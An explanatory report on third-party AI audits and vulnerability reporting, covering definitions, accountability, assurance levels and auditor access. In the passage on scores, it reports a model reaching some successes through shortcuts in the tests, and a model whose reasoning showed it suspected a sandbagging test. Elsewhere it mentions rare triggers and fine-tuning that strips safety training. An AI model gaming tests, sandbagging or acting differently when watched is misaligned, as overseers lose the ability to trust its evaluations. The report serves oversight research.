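# Third-party audits and vulnerability reporting as ways to hold AI developers accountable

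## What are AI audits and vulnerability reports?

AI audits and vulnerability reports are two ways for people outside a technology company to find out whether its AI systems do what the company claims, and what harm they can cause. In a third-party audit, a body independent of the company checks the company or one of its AI systems against stated criteria and issues a conclusion that others can rely on. In a vulnerability report, someone who has found a problem in a system describes it to whoever can fix it. Auditing comes from fields such as financial accounting, and vulnerability reporting comes from software security. Both practices are decades old, but most of their use in AI is more recent.

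*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit in Washington, surveys American bills, executive actions and industry proposals for outside checks on AI as of September 2026. The hope is that outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. CDT also warns that there is little agreement about which risks matter most, and that it is still hard to build a test that reliably measures what it is meant to measure.

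### First, second and third parties

Auditors classify checks by the checker's relationship to the company, a convention that *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out. A company runs a first-party check on its own products, as when its AI ethics team tests a model before launch. A second-party check comes from someone with a contract at stake, either a customer or a contractor working for one side. For example, a city that wants to buy face recognition software might have a firm test it for bias before paying. A third-party check comes from an independent body, usually working to standards that existed before the check began, as when the US Food and Drug Administration examines a medical AI tool before it reaches the market.

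Raji and colleagues give another, less clear-cut example of a third-party audit. In 2018 Facebook engaged a nonprofit, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess the effect on human rights of Facebook's entry into Myanmar. The nonprofit was a separate organisation with its own reputation to protect, but Facebook was its client. Raji and colleagues therefore also distinguish internal oversight, by people with an employment or contractual tie to the company, from external oversight, by people with neither. The Myanmar assessment was a third-party audit but counts as internal oversight because the nonprofit was working for Facebook under contract.

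"Third-party" can describe auditors with very different degrees of independence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) sets out a scale that starts with self-review, followed by review by a second team under the same managers, then by a separate organisation that the audited company pays, and finally by an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. Audited companies pay for most third-party audits of algorithms today. Independence also depends on who controls the audit. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) asks who decides which systems the outsider may examine, which questions the outsider may ask, and how much of the findings others may read.

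The outsider's purpose also matters. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers of the most capable models, says that outside assessors can help confirm safety claims, add independence to the methods and supplement expertise. An assessor brought in for the last of these purposes closely resembles a contractor.

### Audits, evaluations and red-teaming

"Audit", "assessment", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. To see the differences, suppose a company sells hospitals a chatbot that drafts discharge letters, the instructions that patients take home.

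*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for checking the companies that build the most capable models, defines audits and three related terms. An evaluation measures something about an AI system, for example by running the chatbot on 5,000 past cases and counting the letters that leave out a necessary warning about a drug. Verification is narrower and confirms whether one particular claim is true, such as the company's statement that it trained the chatbot on no real patient records. "Assessment" covers both, however rigorous or casual. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

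The hospital chatbot's auditor would treat the count of bad letters as one piece of evidence. The auditor would check whether the error rate is below the limit in the standard, whether staff log complaints from hospitals and anybody reads the log, and whether last month's update changed the results. Unlike an evaluation, which ends in a measurement, an audit ends in a judgment that somebody signs. A company can fail the audit even if the measurement looks fine. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating a test of one part as a verdict on the whole.

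Audits also differ in what they measure a system against. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) was written for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the US Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Its glossary reserves "audit" for independent evaluations against transparent criteria. Such an audit may check only what the company has claimed, in which case a company that claims very little will pass easily. Or it may measure the system against general attributes of trustworthy AI, such as safety and fairness, whatever the company has claimed.

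Probably few of the published documents called AI audits would meet these definitions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, sets three conditions: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an evaluation of the risks of the whole system. Every audit in the review met the third condition, because the reviewers selected for it. Most had no external, independent auditor, and the criteria varied significantly between audits. By comparison, the US aviation regulator's certification scheme requires outside auditors to complete a specific course in quality management.

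Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. Bogen points out that people do this for two different reasons. Finding harms that nobody foresaw requires a broad mix of testers who are free to explore, while checking whether a particular safeguard holds requires specialists, exact definitions and a fixed protocol. Either exercise can supply evidence for an audit, but if a red team finds no problems, that alone shows only that this team found none in the time it had.

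Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, divides auditing differently, into generating facts and analysing evidence. The evaluation group METR generates facts when it tests models for dangerous capabilities. It analysed evidence when it reviewed the report in which Anthropic, a leading AI developer, assessed the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck thinks the two jobs require different skills, and finds it odd that papers on auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, so often treat them as one. He seems right about the skills, but an auditor who only analyses evidence has to trust the company's own measurements, and the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose rank audits largely by how little the auditor takes on trust.

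### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

Outside reporters deal in problems rather than conclusions, and the vocabulary for problems needs some care as well. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of some policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system, whether that policy is explicit or only implied. It is the broadest of the terms that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define for a shared reporting form: a flaw may or may not involve an attacker, and may or may not have hurt anyone yet. If the hospital chatbot tends to omit warnings about blood thinners for patients over eighty, that is a flaw. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to defeat a system's security, for instance one that lets a stranger read other patients' letters. An incident is an event that has already happened and done harm: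 a patient follows a letter with no warning in it, and bleeds. (Safety engineers also speak of a "hazard", meaning conditions that may lead to an incident. Longpre and colleagues define "vulnerability" in the same words and note that security professionals prefer that one.)

The distinction between a flaw and a vulnerability matters in practice because the institutions that handle reports developed to handle vulnerabilities. CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as a weakness whose exploitation damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component (quoted in Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*). Many reports of bias in AI don't fit this definition, and neither would the missing blood-thinner warnings.

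AI systems also make mistakes routinely, which makes it harder to decide what is worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Its users expect it to miss an occasional email, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is very useful. Other errors are so serious that a developer can't accept them even once. Many failures fall between these extremes, and people can disagree about how to treat each one.

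### Planned checks and unplanned finds

Before an audit starts, the auditor and the company (or whoever ordered the audit) agree on the scope, the criteria and the access, which may extend to training records, internal documents and interviews with staff. The audit ends with a conclusion about the system as it stood at the time. Developers keep changing their systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of the conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

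Vulnerability reports are unplanned. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such reports since 1988, describes the process as starting when someone finds a vulnerability. According to CERT/CC, the finder then has to work out how to act on the discovery and whom to inform, and the process ends once there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. The finder usually has only the access any customer has, which is the ability to send the system an input and see what comes back. The finder does not assess the system as a whole.

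In software, the usual way to handle a report is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately and proposes a date for going public, and the two negotiate, sometimes with a go-between. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* distinguishes this from so-called responsible disclosure, in which the finder sets the timetable and expects the vendor to adapt. Bug bounties and safe harbors encourage people to report. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports, and a safe harbor is a promise or rule that protects researchers acting in good faith from lawsuits, prosecution or losing their accounts.

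An auditor with good access can see things that customers never see, but tends to examine what the audit plan covers. Cattell and colleagues imagine a company that says its model is free of demographic bias, and an independent auditor who has confirmed it. Later someone discovers that the model is biased against a group the auditor never examined. Members of that group need to know, the company deserves a chance to fix the model, and the auditor should widen the next audit. None of this can start unless the discoverer has somewhere to report the bias. Vulnerability reports, however, cluster wherever people happened to look, so they don't show how common a problem is or how safe the rest of the system is.

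### Where the ideas came from

Vulnerability reporting is older than auditing in computing. Software companies cannot remove every weakness before release, and CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* notes that other people can also find the ones that remain. The CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities dates from 1999. The Food and Drug Administration now expects makers of medical devices to run disclosure programmes, and federal civilian agencies must have disclosure policies.

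Algorithmic auditing also began with outsiders, mainly academics and investigative journalists who tested systems already in use. One influential study, Gender Shades, found that face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) compared such work to bug bounties and argued that some auditing should be done inside companies. Outside auditors usually arrive after launch, when people may already have been harmed, and they see only a model's outputs. A company's own auditors can examine the training data and advise against a launch. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, described the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which they considered a strength, and presented internal audits as a complement to outside ones.

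A few months later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) included both audits and vulnerability reporting in one list of proposals. Its dozens of authors came from companies, universities and nonprofits. AI companies had by then published many ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether anyone was following them. The report noted that people who board an aeroplane trust its manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, rather than because of a publicity campaign about safety. For AI, it proposed third-party auditing, red-team exercises, payments for reports of bias and safety problems, and the sharing of incidents.

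By 2022, Raji and colleagues thought policymakers had taken the wrong approach to audits. Legislators had come to support them, but mostly ones "commissioned, executed, paid for and controlled by the companies being targeted". Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make anyone accountable. A company can ignore an audit, or even use it in advertising. For example, Clearview AI, a face recognition company, boasted of perfect accuracy under a civil-liberties group's test method while it faced legal action over how it had collected its images of faces.

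### From a finding to a consequence

The NTIA's report turned this worry into a simple model, the accountability chain. It starts with information flow: documentation, disclosures and access to the system. That information supports independent evaluation, including audits and red-teaming. The evaluations then feed into consequences, which may come from liability in court, from regulators or from the market, and only with the consequences does the chain arrive at accountability. "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable," Goodman writes, and the same goes for evaluation. (The NTIA's recommendations were about strengthening the links.)

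In the hospital chatbot example, suppose the company hires a capable, honest auditor and hands over everything the auditor asks for. The auditor finds that one in forty letters to patients over eighty leaves out a warning about blood thinners, and says so in a confidential report. Fixing the problem would delay the launch by three months. The hospitals never see the report, no regulator asks for it, and no patient's lawyer will ever learn it exists. No law holds the company responsible for a bad letter. The company launches on time without fixing the problem, so the audit makes patients no safer even though it was done well.

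Suppose instead that the hospitals' contracts require them to pay only once an independent auditor has passed the chatbot. The auditor still finds the omission in one letter in forty, but a three-month delay now costs the company less than losing its customers, so it fixes the letters. A regulator with the power to halt sales would have much the same effect, as would a court that treated an ignored warning as negligence. If a nurse had spotted the omission and emailed the company instead, the prospect of publication might put some of the same pressure on the company, since hospitals read the news.

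Real audits fairly often fail in this way. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) looked at the work of regulators, law firms, journalists, academics, consultancies and civil-society groups, and found that only some AI audit studies led to the accountability their authors wanted. Accountability can also fail because nobody detects the problem. If patients have a strong right to sue but no outsider has the means to discover that old people's letters lack the warning, a patient who bleeds may never suspect the chatbot.

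## Why not let AI companies check themselves?

An AI company already employs people who test its systems, and they can see more than any outsider. Bringing in outsiders takes time and money, and it exposes the company's secrets to more people. Supporters of outside checks think they are worth these drawbacks for several reasons, each of which depends on a different assumption.

### The case for outsiders

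The most familiar reason is conflict of interest. A developer must decide whether its model is too risky to release while competing for customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that safety teams can be pressured to narrow a test or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) covers a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Other industries don't rely on self-assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that drug companies cannot certify their own drugs, and that credible crash tests come from independent testers. When regulators have deferred too much to a manufacturer, as with Boeing's 737 MAX, the results have been catastrophic.

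This argument assumes that the outsider has less at stake than the company, which isn't always true. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents published alongside new models. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves, and some of the outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Enron's collapse showed how badly an auditor can fail when it depends on a few large clients. The argument is also weaker where a flaw would mainly hurt the company, because the company then has a strong reason to look for it. It is strongest where the harm falls on other people or appears so late that nobody traces it back to the company.

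Outsiders also can't see the facts they would need to judge a safety claim. Published results often omit the exact conditions of a test, and readers can't tell whether the company softened or withheld bad news. Brundage and colleagues argue that disclosure alone won't fix this. Some details would help attackers, some are legitimate trade secrets, and many mean little to a non-expert. A company may also use its riskiest systems only in-house, where no customer can test them. An auditor can examine confidential material and publish only the conclusion.

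Outside audits work only if the auditor has enough access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. This may improve, since key AI companies have committed to giving evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). More access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) draws on 39 experts to match each kind of access to its risks.

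Outsiders may also know things that the company doesn't. A biosecurity specialist may spot a dangerous use of a biology tool that AI researchers would miss. Members of a close team also tend to keep their doubts to themselves, and a newcomer can break the habit. There is some direct evidence that outside testing helps, since testers at the UK's AI Security Institute and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. But a company could get much of this expertise by hiring the specialist, so this argument alone doesn't justify an independent audit. The benefit also depends on outsiders thinking differently from insiders and from one another. If the same few organisations, with the same few funders, test every developer's models, they may share blind spots.

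A company that expects an outside audit may also fix its weaknesses beforehand. For the audit to have this effect, the company has to believe that the auditor would find the weaknesses and that the findings would have consequences. So far there is little public sign of such consequences. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines 179 findings of significant risk from outside evaluations. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate fix that the company had publicly credited to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, so the share they neglected is probably lower. Still, if a company can ignore a finding without anyone noticing, the prospect of another audit gives it little reason to fix weaknesses in advance.

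Finally, customers and insurers need someone they can believe. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can't test either thoroughly, and both makers say theirs is safe. If one maker has spent money on safety but can't prove it, a careless rival can make the same promise at a lower price. Economists call this adverse selection. A credible audit would let the careful maker show the difference, and every hospital could use the same audit. Some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether because they can't estimate the risk. Industries sometimes ask for oversight because they need this kind of trust. Brundage and colleagues note that aviation's leaders championed a federal safety law in 1926 because they thought aeroplanes would never reach their commercial potential without one. Audits can provide this trust only if careless companies find them harder to pass than careful ones do.

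### What a clean report is worth

Some invented numbers show how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the maker of the hospital chatbot claims that it leaves out a necessary drug warning in fewer than one letter in a thousand. Before any check, the hospital gives this claim a 0.70 probability of being true. Imagine 1,000 such claims, of which 700 are true and 300 false.

Suppose that companies checking themselves pass every true claim and 90% of false ones, and that an independent auditor with good access passes 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones. With poor access, the same auditor passes 80% of false claims. The probability that a passed claim is true is the number of true claims that passed divided by the number of all claims that passed.

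| Checker | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Probability that a passed claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 700 | 270 | 700 ÷ 970 ≈ 0.72 |
| Auditor with good access | 665 | 90 | 665 ÷ 755 ≈ 0.88 |
| Auditor with poor access | 665 | 240 | 665 ÷ 905 ≈ 0.73 |

A pass from the company's own check raises the hospital's estimate only from 0.70 to 0.72, so the hospital gains little from reading the report. A pass from an auditor with good access raises it to 0.88. A pass from an equally honest and independent auditor with poor access raises it only to 0.73, so in this example independence adds very little without good access.

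A failed check is informative too. The company in the example never fails a true claim, so if it admits that a claim is false, the hospital can believe it. The auditor with good access wrongly fails 35 true claims, which unfairly delays the companies that made them. If the prospect of an audit led companies to fix enough problems that 800 of the 1,000 claims were true, the probability that a claim passed by this auditor was true would be 760 ÷ 820, or about 0.93.

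Real pass rates would be hard to estimate, because nobody has a list of which safety claims are false.

### The companies' reply

Companies answer that their own staff know the systems best. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work, since internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they developed them. They do have this knowledge, and in the example, the company's staff might be better than any auditor at telling which claims are false. But the 90% figure describes what the company reports, which may differ from what its engineers know.

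The Forum gives outside assessors three possible roles. In confirmation, they check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, especially where a model scored just below a danger threshold, review whether a test measures the right thing, or check the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release. In robustness work, assessors choose their own methods, which can include attacking the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide expertise or extra staff, for instance by designing a biology test for the developer's internal use.

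Supplementation brings in expertise but doesn't address the conflict of interest. Confirmation can catch mistakes and overstated conclusions, but only within a framework the developer chose. The Forum concedes that a review of methods can't detect errors that appear only when the tests run, and that documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may not be how it works in practice. Robustness work comes closest to doing what outsiders are needed for, but the Forum says that outside methods vary in quality and few people have the necessary skills. In the Forum's description of all three roles, developers decide when to bring assessors in and how deep they should go.

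Insiders could do most of the measuring, and outsiders could repeat a sample of it. The outsiders would have to pick the sample for this to deter misreporting.

### False assurance

A weak audit can be worse than none, because people rely on it. Suppose the hospital buys the chatbot only if it thinks the maker's claim is at least 80% likely to be true. With only the company's word, it puts the probability at 72% and doesn't buy. Then an auditor with poor access passes the claim. The hospital assumes the auditor saw everything, raises its estimate to 88%, and buys, which exposes its patients to the risk that the claim is false. It expects about one in eight such claims to be false, when the real figure is more than one in four.

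Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, warned of "audit-washing" in a comment quoted in NTIA's *AI System Evaluations*. It said people can be sure an audit is more than that only if the incentives are right and the auditors have enough independence and access. Bogen (2025) argues in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that vague language also allows "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. Even rules meant to secure independence can leave gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026) finds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one set of rules for evaluators doesn't cover pending job offers from the companies they evaluate.

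Honest auditors can also give false assurance. Financial auditing has long had an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit guarantees that there was no fraud, while the auditor has promised less. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state each AI audit's level of assurance and the assumptions behind it, and they want the audit to lapse when those assumptions stop holding. That should help a hospital's purchasing department more than a patient who hears only that the chatbot has passed an audit.

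The objection applies to weak audits, and self-checks can mislead people too. But companies will tend to choose weak audits unless someone stops them, because those audits are cheaper and easier to pass.

### Measuring what is easy

The easiest thing for auditors to measure may not be the risk itself. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of hacking contests, which might test a model's ability to attack real systems or only its skill at puzzles. Similarly, questions about dangerous germs might measure little more than general knowledge of microbiology.

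Scores can mislead even when the task is a good one. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives several examples. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes through shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. In a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, letting the model process ten times as much text improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest amount tested. Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test.

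None of this favours self-checking, since a company's own tests have the same problems, and outside evaluators ran the tests in these three cases. These problems are a good reason not to let a single score decide whether a company passes.

Perhaps the easiest thing to check is whether a company followed its own safety document, but a company can fully comply with a poor one. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post about New York's law on frontier AI developers, argues that auditors should also repeat the company's capability tests, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the document could control the risks if everyone obeyed it.

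### What audits leave out, and whom they protect

In September 2026 CDT described eight factors it considers necessary for third-party assessment to work. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) opens with three ways a badly built system could fail: it could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is New York City's audit law for hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change much.

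Even a broad audit leaves out some harms. Brundage and colleagues include misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but not slower changes, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI. They compared their categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that the categories covered every entry that involved frontier AI and significant harm. This is reassuring about sudden harms, but the database only lists incidents, and doctors who gradually forget how to write a good discharge letter may never cause one that anyone would log.

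A fair defence of a limited scope is that an auditor can only hold a company to account for harms that its actions caused. Some questions may also not suit an audit at all. At the workshop that Stanford HAI covered, the audit researcher Deb Raji called for audits to include the people and institutions around a system. She also called for outright bans on certain uses of AI, which no audit could then approve.

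CDT's worry about protecting companies follows from one of the selling points of audits. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit can document reasonable care, which makes a company or its customer less likely to look negligent after something goes wrong. If a patient who bled after a bad letter sued, the defence would use that document in court. This may be fair if the audit was thorough, but if the auditor saw very little, the company gets protection it didn't earn.

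*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic of evaluation organisations, argues that these organisations do harm by moving the burden of proof away from AI companies. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. The critic thinks that caution should be the default in these conditions. Outside checks weaken that default if a company may release a model unless an evaluator shows that it is dangerous. The evaluator then carries the burden of proof, usually with less time and information than the company has. If the company has to wait until an auditor is satisfied, the company carries the burden. Outside testing of frontier models has mostly been voluntary, which leaves the burden with the evaluators.

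## How would an audit of an AI company be done?

The fullest answer so far is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues. It was published alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million to pay for 14 staff for two years. AVERI promotes outside audits and works on standards for them, but doesn't plan to become an audit firm. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes it as a think tank with plans for some pilot audits. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for auditors to check, so at least one donor stands to gain if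 audits become common.

The proposal covers companies that develop "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It excludes companies that only build products on somebody else's model, as the maker of the hospital chatbot might. But an audit of such a product is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model's developer.

### The whole company

The auditor would examine the company as a whole, including models that it uses only internally. AVERI emphasises this shift from models to organisations, which Rozenshtein and Brundage discuss in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (2026).

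Brundage and colleagues give several reasons to audit the whole company rather than a single model. A developer runs many models at once, and an internal research model may have broader permissions and weaker safeguards than the public chatbot. The same model can quickly become riskier if an engineer relaxes a filter or connects it to a new tool. A model that behaves safely in a single chat may cause harm as part of an agent that takes long chains of actions. A company can also secure its public product well while leaving its unreleased models exposed, and thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies.

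The auditor would look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. The auditor would check records of computing power because a large unexplained use of chips could mean that the company trained a model in secret. Governance covers who can delay a release, how the company responds to incidents, and what incentives people had when they wrote its safety documents.

### From contract to conclusion

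The audit starts with a contract that sets its scope and each side's duties, although the auditor may widen the scope if something troubling turns up. The auditor then checks the company's claims and compares its practices with criteria drawn from its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Nobody has yet written criteria for frontier AI that are both detailed enough and widely accepted. Existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its contents, so for now an auditor will often have little except the company's own promises to judge it against.

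Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and thresholds and write them down before seeing any results, so that nobody can redefine success afterwards. Auditors also need access to the models and to internal material such as incident reports, meeting notes and records of computing use. The company should not be able to watch the tests or train its models on the questions. If it refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors do.

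The auditor might gather evidence by repeating some of the company's tests, attacking its safeguards, and asking staff whether they follow the written procedures. The auditor also has to confirm that the model being tested is the one customers use.

The company then sees the draft findings. It can correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed, and respond to the conclusions. The auditor records these responses, and an arbitrator settles disputes that would otherwise hold up the audit. The company may also fix problems before publication, which is good for safety but may give readers a flattering picture of how the company behaved before the audit.

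The final report states the scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and the recommended fixes. Directors, senior executives and sometimes regulators receive the full report. The public receives a summary, which the company may write itself as long as the auditor attests that it is fair.

People disagree about how much a company should be allowed to withhold from the public. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies and giving them the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes two critics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician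 who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a proposal that starts with a right to redact has already failed on safety. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. Brundage and colleagues would send disagreements over redaction to an arbitrator or a standards body, which seems better than letting the company decide.

A new model version or a change to the safety settings could make an audit's conclusions out of date. Governance might need a thorough review once or twice a year, and a new release or serious incident would trigger an extra one. Software would monitor whatever changes fastest. There is no agreement yet on how big a change must be to require another review.

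### Four levels of assurance

A three-year check can support stronger conclusions than a three-week one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
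| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some model internals; safety and security documents; decision and incident records; staff from many departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
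| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their internals, training data, internal messages about safety, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

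The levels differ most in how well they detect deception. An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. An AAL-2 audit can also catch sloppiness and cherry-picked test results. Neither is likely to expose a careful fraud. An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment, including a large secret training run. AAL-4 is for cases where the stakes are very high and someone who thinks the company would exploit any chance to cheat wouldn't rely on AAL-3. It borrows from arms control, and its methods include rewarding whistleblowers and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. It could be used to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

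Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. The leaders might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They don't yet recommend the two highest levels for any group, but want the leading companies to try them out. They concede that some other professions wouldn't call an AAL-1 check an audit.

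### One claim at two levels

Suppose a company claims that "unreleased model weights are protected as our framework says". The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Suppose also that the framework, the company's published safety document, allows only 40 named people to access the weights, requires a second person to approve each access, and requires the security team to review the access log every week.

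At AAL-1, the auditor spends most of three weeks testing one system, and questioning a chatbot can't show where the company stores its weights. So for this claim the auditor reads the framework and some internal documents, takes a written statement from the head of security, and interviews a few key people. That might expose an obvious gap, such as a weekly review that nobody has been assigned to do. At best, the auditor can conclude that the company's procedures match the framework on paper and that nothing glaring contradicts its account. This doesn't establish that the weights are protected, because the audit would probably miss a problem such as an old shared account that still gives 200 engineers access to them.

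At AAL-2, the auditor can read internal security documents and records of past incidents, and interview both the engineers who use the weights and their managers. The auditor could also check a sample of the access log. If the log holds 5,000 entries for the year and 50 of them, or 1%, lack the second approval, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50. The auditor could then reasonably report whether staff generally followed the rule in the systems sampled.

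But a theft needs only one access. If only one of the 5,000 log entries is a theft, the same sample of 300 has a 6% chance of including it. Sampling would also miss a thief who copied the weights to a USB stick without leaving an entry, or a theft from a data centre that the auditor didn't examine. The AAL-2 auditor can therefore rule out habitual carelessness in the places sampled, but not a single well-hidden theft or a doctored log.

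Even if the claim is true, the weights could still be unsafe, because 40 people may be too many. To find out, the auditor has to compare the framework with good security practice as well as with what the company does.

### What queries can and cannot show

How an audit is done depends largely on what the auditor is allowed to access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can examine everything inside the model, including its weights and its internal signals as it runs, and can train it further. Grey-box access gives a partial view, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, including training data,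 code, documents and internal test results, and can extend to help from the developer's staff.

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is not enough on its own for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every possible input, so queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Some failures appear only in response to rare triggers that a tester is unlikely to guess. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model to pass without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, since its explanations often don't match how it reached them.

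With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether dangerous abilities come back. Researchers have found that a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a language model's safety training. This matters if thieves might steal the model or customers may retrain it.

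Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to hold many conversations and look for flattery. White-box access also lets the auditor build a simple program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal signals. If the program fails, the model probably has no internal record of the user's politics, and so can't easily pander to them. This is stronger evidence than finding no flattery in many conversations, though the program might fail only because it is poorly built. Casper and colleagues accept that such tools are imperfect.

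Auditors can also search training data for illegal or hateful material that nobody had noticed, and read internal test reports to see how the developer reacted to bad results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for queries because they test the actual system, work whatever its design, and put fewer secrets at risk. But it concludes that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, which is compatible with the view that rigorous audits need more. There is still disagreement about when deeper access is worth the risk of leaks. Google went further in 2021, telling European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

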